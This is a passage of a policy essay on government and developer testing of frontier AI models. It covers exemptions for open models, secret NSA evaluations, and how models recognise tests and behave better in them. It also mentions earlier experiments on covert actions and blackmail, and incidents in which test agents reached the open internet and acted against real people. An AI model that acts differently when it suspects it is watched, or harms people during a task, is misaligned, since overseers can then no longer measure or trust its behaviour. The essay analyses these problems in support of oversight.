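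Exempting downloadable models from testing is the hardest choice to justify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, and Gao's sources at a White House meeting said it applied for the time being. The benefits of open models for competition and defence may be reasons to allow their release, but they don't justify skipping a test beforehand, especially when nobody can reverse the release. The exemption does less harm if open models are much weaker than the best closed ones, but only a test can show whether a particular model is that much weaker.

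"Voluntary" may also be misleading. Gao quotes a Georgetown University analyst saying companies have no room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, whom officials had to approve one by one.

Government testers can be more independent than a developer's staff, but outsiders cannot check secret tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The article proposes adding federally funded research centres as outside assessors and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But neither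 risk explains why the public can't know which deployment modes the framework covers.

### What tests miss

Even a good test covers only a sample of uses. Testers choose which languages, tools and attacks to try, and customers later find others. A developer may also add a tool that turns a chat service into an agent months after testing it. Developers should therefore repeat the relevant tests when the tools, permissions or users change, even if the weights stay the same.

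As in the experiments on covert actions and blackmail, models may also recognize tests and behave better in them. A pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). To see how far this could distort a result, let a be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it does and r₂ its rate when it does not. Then

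Measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose, for illustration, that r₁, the rate when the model suspects a test, is 1%, and r₂, the rate when it doesn't, is 10%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real cases, the rate in real use is about 9.6%, seven times as high. If r₁ and r₂ were equal, the measured rate would match the rate in real use.

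Developers therefore need to measure both rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for reporting how often Claude Mythos 5.2 recognized tests without estimating how much this changed its behaviour. In one set of tests, an automated judge found that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The choice could have been to behave better or only to mention the test, so 43% is not the share of misleading results.

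More realistic tests can make models less likely to consider that they might be in a test. AISI's simulation of a coding agent substantially lowered how often models considered this, compared with the software it was based on. Testers can make such a simulation more realistic by adding real files, tools and internet access, but mistakes can then do real harm.

Some of the security tests of summer 2026 created exposure of this kind. AISI had given agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that a misconfiguration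 had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models had no cyber safeguards during these tests, which is normal for measuring hacking ability but makes a failure of isolation more dangerous. Tests of agents therefore need their own limits on what the agent can reach, and someone who can stop it.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents were disclosed. The labels are too imprecise to show how much the assessment changed. The June card had already called the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "low", while the July card said Anthropic had assessed Fable 5's risk as "very low".

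The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged deployment and live monitoring, since tests before release miss some dangers. A developer could start with a hundred customers and few permissions, then increase both if monitoring revealed no serious problems. This limits exposure while the developer learns how people use the model.

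Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Staged deployment requires the ability to stop, so it suits internal use, chat services, agents and fine-tuned models that the provider hosts. A developer can first offer an open-weight model through a hosted service, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot return to an earlier stage.
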